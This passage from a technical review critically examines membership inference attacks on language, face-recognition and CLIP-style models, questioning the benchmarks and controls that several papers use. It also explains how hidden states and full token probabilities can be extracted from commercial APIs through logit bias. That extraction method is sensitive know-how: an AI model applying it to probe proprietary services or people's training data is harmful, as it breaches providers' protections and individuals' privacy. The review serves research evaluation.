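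The results are also too good for a membership test. The benchmark assumes that the models trained on the original articles, which would make each non-member a near-duplicate of a training text. Training on near-duplicates normally makes a non-member look familiar, so this benchmark should be harder than a random split. An AUC of 0.996 makes more sense if the detector has learned to recognise machine rewriting.

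### Following a text through the layers

*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) introduces memTrace, a detector that measures how far a text's hidden states move between consecutive layers, how confident the model's predictions are, and how each attention head distributes its attention over the tokens. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then learns from labelled members and non-members which of these statistics separate the two groups.

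Makhija and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.85 for their method, memTrace. Some of their tests use date-split benchmarks, but others use MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues built from the training and held-out portions of the Pile. The main results use a version of MIMIR with only light filtering of the held-out texts, so it should be close to a random split. The table gives memTrace's AUC, with perplexity's in brackets.

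| Part of MIMIR | Pythia-6.9B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.89 (0.52) | 0.90 (0.54) |
| PubMed Central | 0.84 (0.52) | 0.80 (0.51) |
| Hacker News | 0.83 (0.52) | 0.85 (0.51) |
| GitHub | 0.77 (0.65) | 0.78 (0.67) |

The LLaMA column casts serious doubt on these results. Pythia was trained on the Pile's training portion, so MIMIR's labels are correct for it. But Meta assembled LLaMA's training data separately, and the Pile's random split didn't affect which Wikipedia articles or code files Meta included. LLaMA probably trained on many texts from both sides of the split. A membership test should therefore score about 0.5 on LLaMA, yet memTrace does as well on it as on Pythia.

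LLaMA is a control here, and its results suggest that memTrace mostly detects some difference between the groups other than whether the model was trained on them. That difference could be in the texts themselves or in how the experiment processed them. Makhija and colleagues instead see the consistency across models as a sign that language models are inherently vulnerable to membership inference.

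The researchers also tested memTrace on copies of the texts in which another model had replaced about 15% of the tokens. On Wikipedia with Pythia-1B, memTrace classified only 14.6% of the altered members as members. This could mean that it responds to the exact wording of a record, but the replacements may also have made the texts look unnatural. Some signal survived the changes, since 91% of the altered texts that memTrace flagged came from members.

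*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses only attention patterns. It compares the patterns of adjacent layers and measures how they change after dropping tokens, replacing tokens or adding unrelated text in front. A small neural network learns to classify texts from these measurements. On WikiMIA's 32-token passages, the AUC was 0.976 to 0.997 across five models, but a blind baseline can separate WikiMIA's groups almost as well.

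The results on MIMIR are more varied. With Pythia-6.9B, AttenMIA scored 1.00 on mathematics problems and code, 0.73 on Wikipedia and 0.71 on general web pages. Perplexity scored 0.86 on the mathematics and 0.88 on the code, whereas likelihood-based scores are usually near chance on random splits of the Pile. The members and non-members had therefore probably gone through one of MIMIR's stricter overlap filters, which leave mainly unusual texts among the non-members. AttenMIA's 0.71 on the web pages is harder to attribute to filtering, because perplexity scored only 0.54 there, but Zaree and colleagues report no blind baseline or control model for it.

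Zaree and colleagues also tested their attack, AttenMIA, on Pythia models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. The AUC on code and Hacker News posts changed by at most 0.02. They conclude that removing duplicates doesn't protect training data from the attack. But the AUC would also barely change if AttenMIA were responding to features of the texts unrelated to training.

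### Measuring the response to a gradient step

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) takes a question and its answer and adjusts the model's weights by one step of gradient ascent to make the answer less likely. It records the loss, the logit of the answer's first token, and the position of the final-layer hidden state along a random direction, both before and after the step, which gives six features. The seventh is the distance the hidden state moved. A logistic classifier combines all seven, and the original weights are restored before the next example is tested.

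Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the members of three question-and-answer datasets. G-Drift's AUC ranged from 0.90 to nearly 1.00, while Min-K% scored 0.82 to 0.90.

The non-members make these results hard to interpret. Some are facts about events after the model's training data ended, and others pair a question with a plausible but wrong answer. A model that has learned the capital of France will give "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" even if it never trained on that exact question. The classifier may therefore be separating true answers from false ones, or old facts from new ones. Running the classifier on the models before fine-tuning would show how much of the AUC comes from these differences, but Ranjan and colleagues don't report this test.

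The gradient step itself contributes little. With Llama-3 on WikiMIA, removing the measurements taken after the step lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950. The formula for the output layer suggests why. If the step changed only the output weights, the logit of the correct answer y would change by

Δz_y = −η · ‖h‖² · (1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the answer before the step. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and the hidden state (3, 1), whose squared length is 10, the logit falls by 0.08 if p_y is 0.2 and by 0.01 if p_y is 0.9. Everything on the right-hand side is known before the step, so the step adds no information about this logit. The real step also changes the lower layers, and any new information would have to come from there.

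It is also unclear whether the hidden state moves more or less for text the model was trained on. On the WikiMIA test with Llama-3, it moved less for members than for non-members along the random direction, with averages of 0.332 and 0.505 on a normalised scale. But in an example about the Eiffel Tower, it moved by about 0.99 in a model trained on the fact and by less than 0.1 in one that was not. Zaree and colleagues likewise describe the attention patterns of members in one place as more sensitive to changes in the text, and in another as more stable. A trained classifier can succeed either way because it learns the direction of the difference from the labels, so its success doesn't support one explanation over the other.

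### NART on fine-tuned models

NART (Neural Activations Reveal Training) is the most thoroughly tested of these detectors. Tan and colleagues cut each text into 128-token pieces and put each piece into a prompt to continue or analyse it. They then record the activations inside every layer at the last token, which in GPT2-xl gives 6,400 values for each of 48 layers.

After rescaling, this gives a table of numbers for each piece, with one row per layer. Two cheaper versions of NART replace each row with summary statistics or a histogram. A network originally designed for recognising images then turns the table into a short vector, or embedding. It learns from triplets that consist of an anchor, a positive example from the same group as the anchor, and a negative example from the other group:

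loss = max(distance(anchor, positive) − distance(anchor, negative) + 1, 0)

If the positive example is 0.4 away from the anchor and the negative example is 1.1 away, the loss is 0.4 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the negative example is at least 1 further from the anchor than the positive one. Training therefore pulls members towards other members and pushes members and non-members apart.

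To classify a new piece, NART finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples in this embedding space and copies its label. It classifies a text as a member if at least half of the text's pieces are labelled as members.

The main tests use Wikipedia pages, news articles and scientific papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on part of each set and drew members and non-members at random from the same set. NART's AUC was between 0.965 and 0.999 for every combination of model, dataset and version. On the Wikipedia pages and scientific papers, it found 93% to 99% of members at an FPR of 1% in the three models they tested at that rate.

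A difference in date or topic cannot explain these results, because the split is random and Tan and colleagues' three blind baselines had AUCs between 0.489 and 0.526 across all three datasets. The unusual image network isn't essential either, since an ordinary logistic regression trained on 200 labelled examples reached 0.946 to 0.962 on the scientific papers. The triplet network helps most when labels are scarce. With 50 examples, it still reached at least 0.988, while logistic regression fell to between 0.849 and 0.902.

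The loss, however, barely separated the same members and non-members, with an AUC of only 0.482 to 0.531. This is puzzling, because the models went through the fine-tuning texts three or four times, which should have lowered the loss on them. The models' continuations also differed little between the two groups. On a measure of word overlap with the original text, LLaMA2-7B scored 0.755 for Wikipedia pages in the fine-tuning set and 0.748 for held-out pages. Tan and colleagues take such small gaps as a sign that the models did not overfit.

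The results are compatible, because a model can store information about a text without making its next tokens much more likely. Still, it would be surprising if training changed the activations enough for nearly perfect detection while barely changing the loss it was meant to reduce. The loss test may also have been weak for some technical reason, since Min-K%, which uses the same token probabilities, reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.72 on the Wikipedia pages and news articles.

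Running NART on the models before they were fine-tuned would help settle this. A score well above 0.5 on those models would point to another cause, such as a difference in how the experiment processed the two groups. Tan and colleagues do not report this control.

Some of their other results do support a real effect of training. They fine-tuned the models over several rounds and used a detector trained on later data to test for texts from the first round. For GPT2-xl on news articles, the AUC fell from 0.971 after three rounds to 0.843 after six, as expected if later training gradually erased the effect of earlier training. A mismatch between the old and new data could also have contributed to the drop.

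NART responds to content more than exact wording. When GPT-4o paraphrased the texts, the AUC remained between 0.953 and 0.997, although the models had trained only on the originals. This helps find reworded copies of a protected article, but these detections are false positives when the test is for whether a model trained on one exact record.

### NART on an unseen source and on pretrained models

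If fine-tuning changes activations in similar ways across text sources, a detector trained on some sources should also work on others. Tan and colleagues trained NART on two of their three datasets and tested it on the third. The table gives the AUC for each model.

| Training sources | Test source | GPT2-xl | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, papers | Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
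| Wikipedia, news | Papers | 0.918 | 0.751 | 0.970 |
| Wikipedia, papers | News | 0.712 | 0.889 | 0.762 |

The first row suggests that sources share part of the signal, but the last row shows that an investigator can't rely on this. On news articles from GPT2-xl, the detector found only 20.6% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Tan and colleagues recommend including at least a few labelled examples from the source being tested.

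Pretraining is a harder case, because a model usually sees each text only once among billions of others. Tan and colleagues tested two pretrained models with public training data, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each dataset:

| Model and dataset | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, the Pile | 0.923 | 68.3% | 18.8% |
| Pythia-12B, MIMIR | 0.955 | 80.2% | 30.5% |
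| DCLM-1B, DCLM | 0.974 | 97.0% | 38.6% |

These AUCs are far higher than other methods achieve on comparable data. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2025) reports up to 5,760 experiments for each of eleven tests based mainly on model outputs, using the Pile and another public corpus. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52. The probe with planted members uses hidden states, but scored only 0.540 on questions a model had seen once.

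NART may have found a signal that the other methods miss, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the fine-tuned models. Tan and colleagues ran no blind baselines on the pretraining datasets and tested no control model. Both checks matter for MIMIR in particular, because a bag-of-words classifier can recognise the filtered non-members in some versions of it, and memTrace separated MIMIR's members from its non-members on a model to which those labels do not apply.

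The TPR at 1% FPR is also uncertain. In their main experiments, Tan and colleagues used three texts for training for every one they tested. If the ratio was the same here, about 250 non-members would remain for testing, so an FPR of 1% would mean two or three false positives. With two, the 95% confidence interval for the true FPR would be about 0.1% to 2.9%. Across that interval, if 1% of the candidate texts were members, about 10% to 75% of the positives on MIMIR would be correct.

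Using NART on a model with secret training data again raises the problem of obtaining labelled examples. Tan and colleagues avoid date splits in their main evaluation but suggest that an auditor could use one to get these examples. The detector could then learn to recognise when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

Some of the labels would also be wrong, since no developer trains on everything published before a given date. When Tan and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the examples, the AUC on fine-tuned models fell to between 0.768 and 0.946. Choosing texts at random to add to the training data would avoid both problems. But a detector trained on recently added texts might miss the fainter effects of a text the model saw once during pretraining.

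### Which layers carry the signal?

The studies differ on which layers give the strongest signal. Makhija and colleagues found the highest AUC in the middle layers of two Pythia models and a lower one at the final layer. Ranjan and colleagues found with LUMIA that deeper layers often separated the groups better. Zaree and colleagues found a usable signal in every layer of Pythia-1.4B and got the best results by combining all 24. NA-PDD gained little from combining layers. Its AUC on the back-translated news articles was 0.896 with one layer and 0.912 with five.

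Chen and colleagues measured how clearly members and non-members form separate clusters in embedding space. They found poor separation at the last layer and better separation in larger models. Their measure compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups' centres, so it could miss a difference along a single direction, which a probe would find.

NART's results vary most from layer to layer. Tan and colleagues trained it on single layers of LLaMA3-8B, which has 32, and measured these AUCs:

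| Dataset | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| News | 0.507 | 0.987 | 0.779 | 0.569 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Papers | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Tan and colleagues attribute the fluctuations on news articles to unstable low-level features in the early and middle layers. But each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so information present at layers 7 and 25 is probably present at layer 18 too. It seems more likely that training the detector sometimes failed.

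The high scores at layer 1 are harder to explain. The model has mixed information between tokens only once by then, so the activations reflect little more than which words occur in the text. Yet a bag-of-words classifier was near chance on the same texts. For the first layer to identify members with an AUC of 0.99, fine-tuning would have to make its weights respond differently to thousands of particular combinations of words. This is another reason to test NART on the models before fine-tuning.

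A detector that relies on topic or style could also do best in the middle layers, so the location of the signal does not show whether it comes from membership.

### Which tokens carry the signal?

The evidence on token positions is more consistent, partly because the last token is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole text. Across three models and three datasets, NART's AUC was 0.977 to 0.998 at the last token and 0.489 to 0.601 at the first. The low scores at the first token make some experimental errors less likely. For example, if members and non-members had been run at different numerical precision, the first-token scores might have been high too.

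Hidden states from a token in the middle of the input gave very uneven results. On scientific papers, the AUC was 0.993 for LLaMA3-8B but 0.538 for Mistral-7B. In both models, the middle token comes after about half of the input, so the amount of text the model has processed can't be the only factor.

Adding a question after the text can also improve the probe's results. Liu and colleagues followed each text with a question, such as whether the statement above was correct, and read the hidden state at the last token of the whole prompt. On ArxivMIA with TinyLLaMA, the probe's AUC was 0.543 without a question and between 0.570 and 0.592 with eight different wordings of the question. The question may help because it makes every prompt end the same way, whereas a text can end with any word or punctuation mark.

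Detectors can also combine information from all tokens. Makhija and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty about the next token varied more from position to position in members than in non-members. They suggest that uncertainty becomes very low at a few points where the text contains a familiar pattern. Min-K% similarly concentrates on a small part of the text. But the difference in variability comes from the same experiments in which memTrace performed equally well on LLaMA, so it may have other causes.

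Longer texts are not always easier to identify. NART's AUC on scientific papers rose with length and levelled off at around 128 tokens. But AttenMIA's AUC on WikiMIA with Pythia-6.9B fell from 0.989 for 32 tokens to 0.928 for 128 tokens, and its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 86.4% to 39.8%. Zaree and colleagues suggest that longer contexts add noise that hides the signal. WikiMIA also has fewer long passages, so the classifier has fewer examples to learn from.

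## How can a familiarity score be built from outputs alone?

Most people who want to know whether a model was trained on their data cannot read its hidden states, so they have to use the outputs the service returns. If it returns embeddings, distances in the embedding space can serve as familiarity scores. If it returns token probabilities, an outsider can sometimes calculate the final hidden state from them. If it returns only text, there are no representations to measure, so the scores use word overlap or the consistency of answers instead.

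### Comparing altered copies of a picture

Contrastive learning is a common way to train an image encoder without labels. The training program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or removing the colour. It then adjusts the encoder so that the two copies get similar embeddings and copies of different pictures get dissimilar ones. An overfitted encoder should therefore place altered copies of a training picture closer together than copies of a new one.

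*EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) built a membership test on this expectation. They made ten altered copies of a picture, embedded them all, and computed the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1) of each of the 45 pairs. The simplest version averages the 45 values and applies a threshold. A better version sorts them and passes the list to a small neural network. To get examples labelled as members or non-members, they trained their own encoder, called a shadow encoder, on half of a separate set of pictures.

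On CIFAR-10, the sorted list was 91.4% accurate when the shadow encoder matched the target in data source, architecture and training method, and 86.2% accurate when it matched in none of them. The average alone was 86.6% and 82.1% accurate in the same two cases. A classifier that used the embedding of a single picture, with no comparisons, was no better than chance.

Liu, Jia and colleagues explain that a single embedding doesn't show whether the encoder has overfitted to the picture. But the classifier had also learned positions in the shadow encoder's space, which usually mean nothing in another encoder's space. Similarities between embeddings don't depend on the choice of axes, so a rule based on them can be learned on one encoder and work on another.

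These encoders were easy to test because each had trained for 1,600 passes over only 10,000 pictures. Accuracy fell when the training set was larger. Liu, Jia and colleagues also tried the test on CLIP, an OpenAI encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and reported accuracies of 66% to 75%.

The CLIP result is weak evidence. OpenAI has not published the training data, so the "members" were images from Google and Flickr searches that might be in it. To get images that were certainly not in the training data, the researchers joined pairs of search results into single images. Two random crops of a joined image can show unrelated scenes, so their embeddings would differ more than usual whatever CLIP had trained on.

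### Clusters of faces

A face recognition model returns an embedding of length 1 for each photograph, and a system compares two faces by the dot product of their embeddings. During training, each person in the data is assigned a vector. The loss penalises the model unless a photograph's embedding is closer to the vector for the person shown than to any other person's vector by a set margin. This pulls the embeddings of each person's photographs into a tight cluster.

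Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*, measured how far these clusters differ from those of people the model never saw. The question here is whether the model trained on photographs of a given person, not on one particular photograph. For a person with k photographs and embeddings e₁ … e_k, they computed four statistics:

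mean similarity = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs

concentration = R(d − R²) / (1 − R²), where R = ‖(e₁ + … + e_k) / k‖

penalised logit = average of s · cos(θᵢ + m)

prototype score = log [ exp(s · cos(θ + m)) / (exp(s · cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ exp(s · cos θⱼ)) ]

Here d is the number of entries in an embedding, which is 512, and R is the length of the average embedding. R equals 1 if all the photographs get the same embedding and falls as the embeddings spread out. In the penalised logit, θᵢ is the angle between photograph i and the average direction of the person's other photographs. The prototype score imitates the training loss. It uses the angle θ to the person's own average direction and the angles θⱼ to the average directions of everyone else in the test set, so its values depend on who else is in that set.

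Mean similarity and concentration need only the embeddings. The penalised logit and the prototype score also need the scale s and the margin m from training, so they require grey-box access. (The formulas show the margin as one common loss, ArcFace, applies it, with s = 64 and m = 0.5.)

Concentration adds less to mean similarity than its formula suggests. Because the embeddings have length 1,

R² = (1 + (k − 1) · mean similarity) / k

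so the two statistics rank people identically if everyone has the same number of photographs. Otherwise concentration favours people with few. At a mean similarity of 0.6, it is about 2,290 for someone with two photographs and 1,060 for someone with twenty.

Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 models, one for every combination of three network sizes, three loss functions, four training lengths and five settings for the number of people in the training data. All the training photographs came from WebFace4M, which contains about 4 million photographs of 205,990 people. The main non-members were people in WebFace4M whom the researchers had randomly left out of training. The table gives the range of AUCs across the nine combinations of network size and loss function after 40 passes through the data.

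| People in the training data | Best single statistic | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.80 |

A small neural network combined the statistics. It learned from labelled people in the same model's data, so an outsider would need to know some of the people in that data to repeat this method.

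The number of people in the training data had the largest effect, explaining at least 95% of the variation in AUC that remained after accounting for the other factors. By the same measure, training length explained at least 89%, network size at most 9% and the loss function at most 4%. Longer training raised AUC, but less in models trained on more people. Going from 5 to 40 passes through the training data raised the AUC of mean similarity by 0.38 with 10,000 people and by 0.16 with 100,000.

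The figure for network size is low partly because nearly every model leaks almost perfectly when the data contains few people, leaving little room for size to make a difference. With 100,000 people, the combined AUC was 0.68 to 0.71 for the smallest network and 0.79 to 0.80 for the largest.

The models with the strongest signal were the worst at recognising faces, so near-perfect AUCs at 1,000 people are weak evidence about how a working product would behave. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a TPR of only about 13% at 1% FPR. The members' photographs also appear to be ones the models trained on, and new photographs of the same people might give weaker results. However, Öztürk and Marcel point out that a classifier using the raw embeddings might detect more signal than these four statistics do.

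Öztürk and Marcel also compared the members with people from eight other collections, which shows how much distribution shift can add. Two of the test sets contain the same 500 people, but one has only front views and the other also has side views. Side views spread out a person's embeddings, just as being absent from the training data does. For models trained on 100,000 people, they estimate that adding side views would raise the AUC of mean similarity by 0.26. Training itself accounts for 0.21 above chance, and lower image quality adds about 0.22.

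The shift can also work in the other direction. On the set with only front views, the AUC of mean similarity rose from 0.51–0.62 for models trained on 50,000 people to 0.73–0.78 for models trained on all 205,990, although training on more people should have weakened the signal. Öztürk and Marcel orient every AUC to be above 0.5, so the increase probably occurred because the ranking had reversed, with strangers photographed from the front forming tighter clusters than training members photographed from all angles.

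### Searching for an image that matches a name

Some encoders handle two kinds of input. CLIP places a caption close to its image, and CLAP places a description close to its sound recording. In *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wanted to test, without submitting a photograph or recording of a person, whether such a model had trained on that person's face or voice.

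Their method, UMID, starts by embedding the person's name. It then takes an image of random noise and changes it step by step until its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the name's. Repeating this from fresh noise gives several final embeddings v₁ … vₙ, with mean v̄. If v is the embedding of the name, UMID computes

similarity = v · v̄, variability = average of ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²

Suppose the name's embedding is (1, 0) and two runs end at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their mean is (0.8, 0.4), so the similarity is 0.8 and the variability is 0.2. For embeddings of length 1, variability equals 1 − ‖v̄‖², where v̄ is the mean embedding. The concentration statistic for faces is based on the same measure of spread. Cheng and colleagues expect names from the training data to have higher similarity and lower variability, because training has tied each name to a particular region of the embedding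 space.

For comparison, UMID runs the same search on 100 nonsense strings. It trains four anomaly detectors on those results and classifies a name as a member if at least three of them flag the name's results as anomalous.

UMID submits only text, but it needs more than the model's outputs. It adjusts the noise image using gradients through the image encoder, which in practice requires the weights. Cheng and colleagues call this grey-box access and have in mind auditors who hold the weights but may not handle biometric data.

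The CLIP models were trained from scratch on a large set of captioned images plus photographs of 100 celebrities, with another 100 celebrities held out. UMID's accuracy was 90% to 95% on models with convolutional image encoders but only 68% to 69% on those with a vision transformer. On CLAP models, it was 91% to 93% for one collection of speakers and 82% for another.

In the first CLIP test, the reported precision and recall imply that UMID wrongly flagged about 16% of the held-out people. At that rate, if 1% of the names tested were members, about 6% of the names it flagged would be members. Cheng and colleagues also report a test in which one person in ten was a member, with an FPR of 3.2% at a TPR of 90%. With those error rates and 1% membership, about 22% of the flagged names would be members.

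Accuracy was nearly the same whether the training data contained one photograph of each member or 75. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a single photograph is enough to leave a trace. The same result would also be expected if the two groups of names differed in some other way, such as how often they occur in the other captions. Running UMID on a model trained on neither group would distinguish between these explanations.

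### Recovering the final hidden state from token probabilities

A language model computes its logits as z = Wh, and this relation can be run backwards. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this at about the same time to extract information from commercial models. By the definition of the softmax function,

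log pᵢ = zᵢ − c, where c = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The log-probabilities are therefore the logits shifted by a constant. The constant is unknown, but it is the same for every token.

Take a model with two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose it returns log-probabilities of −0.349, −3.349 and −1.349. Writing h = (h₁, h₂), we have

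h₁ = −0.349 + c
h₂ = −3.349 + c
h₁ + h₂ = −1.349 + c

Adding the first two equations gives h₁ + h₂ = −3.698 + 2c. Setting this equal to the third gives c = 2.349, so h = (2, −1).

Finlayson and colleagues eliminate the unknown constant c by subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability and the average row of W from each row. Only h then remains to be found. Recovering a hidden state with 4,096 entries takes the log-probabilities of about 4,097 suitable tokens. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so least squares can use the extra ones to average out rounding errors. The method fails only if some change to h would raise every logit by the same amount, because that change would not affect the probabilities.

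Anyone who knows W and sees enough log-probabilities can therefore compute most of the earlier geometric scores at the final layer. This could apply to a private model made by fine-tuning the lower layers of a public one and leaving W unchanged. Finlayson, Carlini and their colleagues studied the models rather than their training data, so their results do not show how well a membership test on recovered states would work.

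Services that return log-probabilities usually give them for only a few of the most likely tokens. Some also let users add a bias β to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to block a word. That option is enough to reveal the rest. If v is the most likely token without any bias, and p′ denotes probabilities after adding β to token i,

log pᵢ = log p′ᵢ − β − log p′ᵥ + log pᵥ

In the example, adding 10 to the second token's logit changes its log-probability to −0.001 and the top token's to −7.001. The formula gives −0.001 − 10 + 7.001 − 0.349 = −3.349, the original value. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that getting one complete output from a service that shows five tokens at a time, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would take 25,000 queries. Once enough complete outputs have been collected, each new one takes only about 800 queries, because all outputs lie in a space with only as many dimensions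 as h. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make such extraction harder after Carlini and colleagues told them about it.

This method recovers only the last layer's hidden state. Several of the detectors described earlier use activations from intermediate layers, which cannot be computed from W and the output. Many models also rescale the hidden state just before multiplying it by W, so the method recovers the rescaled vector, which may have lost most of the information in its original length.

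If W is secret, an outsider can still collect the logits for many prompts and factor the resulting table into two smaller ones. Carlini and colleagues did this for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. But the factors are not unique. For any invertible matrix G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

so the logits cannot show whether the hidden state is h or G⁻¹h. In the example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of h gives the rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) and the hidden state (1, −1). The logits are still 2, −1 and 1.

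Some geometric scores are unaffected by this ambiguity. Mahalanobis distance, the whitened direction and an unpenalised logistic probe adapt to a linear change of axes, so they give the same scores for h and G⁻¹h if we fit them to recovered states from the same model. Scores based on vector length, Euclidean distance or the plain difference-of-means direction change. The state in the example has a length of 2.24 in the original axes and 1.41 in the new ones.

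Finlayson and colleagues suggest that assuming every row of W has the same length would narrow the ambiguity to a rotation. Lengths and distances would then be correct up to a common scale, but the spread of activation over individual entries would still be unknown.

### Comparing continuations with the real text

Text outputs don't include the model's internal vectors, so *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses word overlap instead. Its method, SaMIA, gives the model the first half of a text and samples ten continuations. Each continuation's score is the share of words in the real second half that it contains, and SaMIA averages the ten scores. Suppose the real text continues "the ferry sank off the coast" and the model writes "the ferry left the harbour early". Three of the six real words have a match ("the" twice and "ferry"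 once), so this continuation scores 0.5.

The method relies on the fact that, with enough samples, the share of continuations that exactly match a text approaches the probability the model assigns to it. Ten samples are far too few to estimate that probability. If a model assigned each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, it would produce the exact sequence about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Measuring overlap counts partial matches, but a continuation can also overlap with the text by using common words or staying on topic.

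SaMIA did better on longer texts. On WikiMIA with OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, its AUC was 0.55 for passages of length 32 and 0.80 for length 256. Average loss scored 0.61 and 0.64 on the same passages. However, WikiMIA's non-members describe recent events, and a model will rarely produce names that were absent from its training data. A high score may therefore mean that the training data covered the event, even if it didn't include the page. Kaneko and colleagues report no test with a random split in their main results.

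Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used a stricter measure of overlap on 50 to 100 continuations:

coverage = share of words in the real ending that lie in a run of at least L words also found in the continuation

With L = 2, the ferry example scores 2/6, because "the ferry" is the only shared run. One variant combines coverage over several values of L, and another uses the longest shared run. The final score can be the average over all continuations or the maximum, in which case one close reproduction is enough for a high score. Performance improved as the number of samples increased.

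| Test set | Members | Non-members | Model | AUC of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | Articles from before 2017 | Articles from after March 2024 | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| WikiMIA-24 | Same | Same | LLaMA-65B | 0.64 |
| WikiMIA-2024 Hard | Versions from the end of 2016 | Versions of the same articles from 2024 or later | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| WikiMIA-2024 Hard | Same | Same | LLaMA-65B | 0.64 |
| BookMIA | Passages from famous books | Passages from books published after 2023 | Three GPT-3.5 models | 0.84 to 0.91 |
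| TÜLU Mix | Instruction data used in fine-tuning | Instruction data left out | Seven TÜLU models | 0.72 to 0.85 |

The BookMIA result is no better than the blind baseline of 0.914 that Das and colleagues reached without using any model. For TÜLU Mix, the members and non-members come from different instruction datasets, so differences in style may explain part of the score.

GPT-4's AUC drops from 0.84 to 0.57 when WikiMIA uses old and new versions of the same articles, which removes most differences in topic. Much of the 0.84 was therefore probably due to recent subjects. But the change also makes every non-member closely resemble a member. GPT-4's training data runs to late 2023, so it probably includes later versions of these articles that share much of their wording with the 2024 text. This overlap would lower the AUC even if the model remembered the old version well.

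The evidence is mixed for Hallinan and colleagues' conclusion that newer OpenAI models resist membership inference better. GPT-4 scored well above the GPT-3.5 models on WikiMIA-24 but slightly below most of them on the harder set. On that harder set, coverage clearly succeeded only on LLaMA-65B, where it scored 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the average loss, even though it used only generated text.

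Another approach, DE-COP, is to ask the model to pick the original passage from a list that also contains paraphrases. When Hallinan and colleagues tested it for comparison, it reached an AUC of about 0.85 on BookMIA with two GPT-3.5 models but was close to chance on nearly all other combinations of test set and model. They suggest that weaker models don't answer multiple-choice questions reliably enough.

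### Questioning a model about a person

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, ask more broadly whether the training data contained any information about a given person or organisation. They use only the model's answers, whereas methods based on internal features for known names address much the same question but need access to hidden states.

Their prompt gives the name and a list of clues, then asks who the person is. For people, there are 20 clues, all names, dates or other terms from the person's Wikipedia page. Zhu and Yang collect up to 25 answers in one of five ways:

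- changing the randomness of the model's sampling
- changing the order of the clues
- using different subsets of the clues
- starting with no clues and adding them one at a time
- replacing one clue at a time with something unrelated

If the model has learned about the person, its answers should agree with one another, whereas made-up answers should vary. A separate text encoder measures how similar the answers are, and a classifier trained on known cases uses that similarity to predict whether the model has learned about the person. The similarity is computed from the encoder's internal representations, not those of the model being tested.

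On OpenLLaMA-7B, whose training data is public, the best AUC was 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations. For people, changing the order of the clues gave nearly the same AUC as changing the subset of clues. But at a false positive rate of 1%, changing the order detected at most 31% of members, while changing the subset detected up to 73%. These detection rates are uncertain because the test set had 200 non-members, so a 1% rate is only two false positives. On Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data is not public, the best AUC for people was 0.938.

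Zhu and Yang's method of making non-members casts doubt on all these figures. They joined the first half of one name to the second half of another, and took each clue from a different random page. A real person's clues fit together. They might include, for example, a team, its stadium and the years someone played there. A model trained on nothing about that player could still infer from these clues that the person was a footballer, and answer consistently. An invented person's 20 clues are unrelated. Qwen's outputs sometimes mentioned this, and one described its list as "a random assortment of names and dates".

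Other results fit this explanation. The AUC for people rose sharply as the number of clues grew to 20, and it was lowest when the clues were added one at a time, a method that starts from the name alone. A model with 7 billion weights also seems unlikely to know nearly all of 1,000 people drawn at random from Wikipedia, since even an 11-billion-weight model in the Polish experiments answered correctly only 6% of the time about the least-viewed names. A better test would use invented people with clues that fit together, or real people who became known only after the model's training ended.

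Zhu and Yang also offer a proof that questioning a model can reveal facts about a person only if those facts were in the training data. The proof assumes that a model never produces facts about people it has not seen, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They acknowledge that real models make things up, and rely on made-up answers changing from one prompt to the next. But these answers may stay the same when the clues suggest an obvious one. Refusals also cause a problem for the classifier, because a model that gives the same refusal for every unknown name is consistent too.

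## Do hidden states reveal more than likelihood does?

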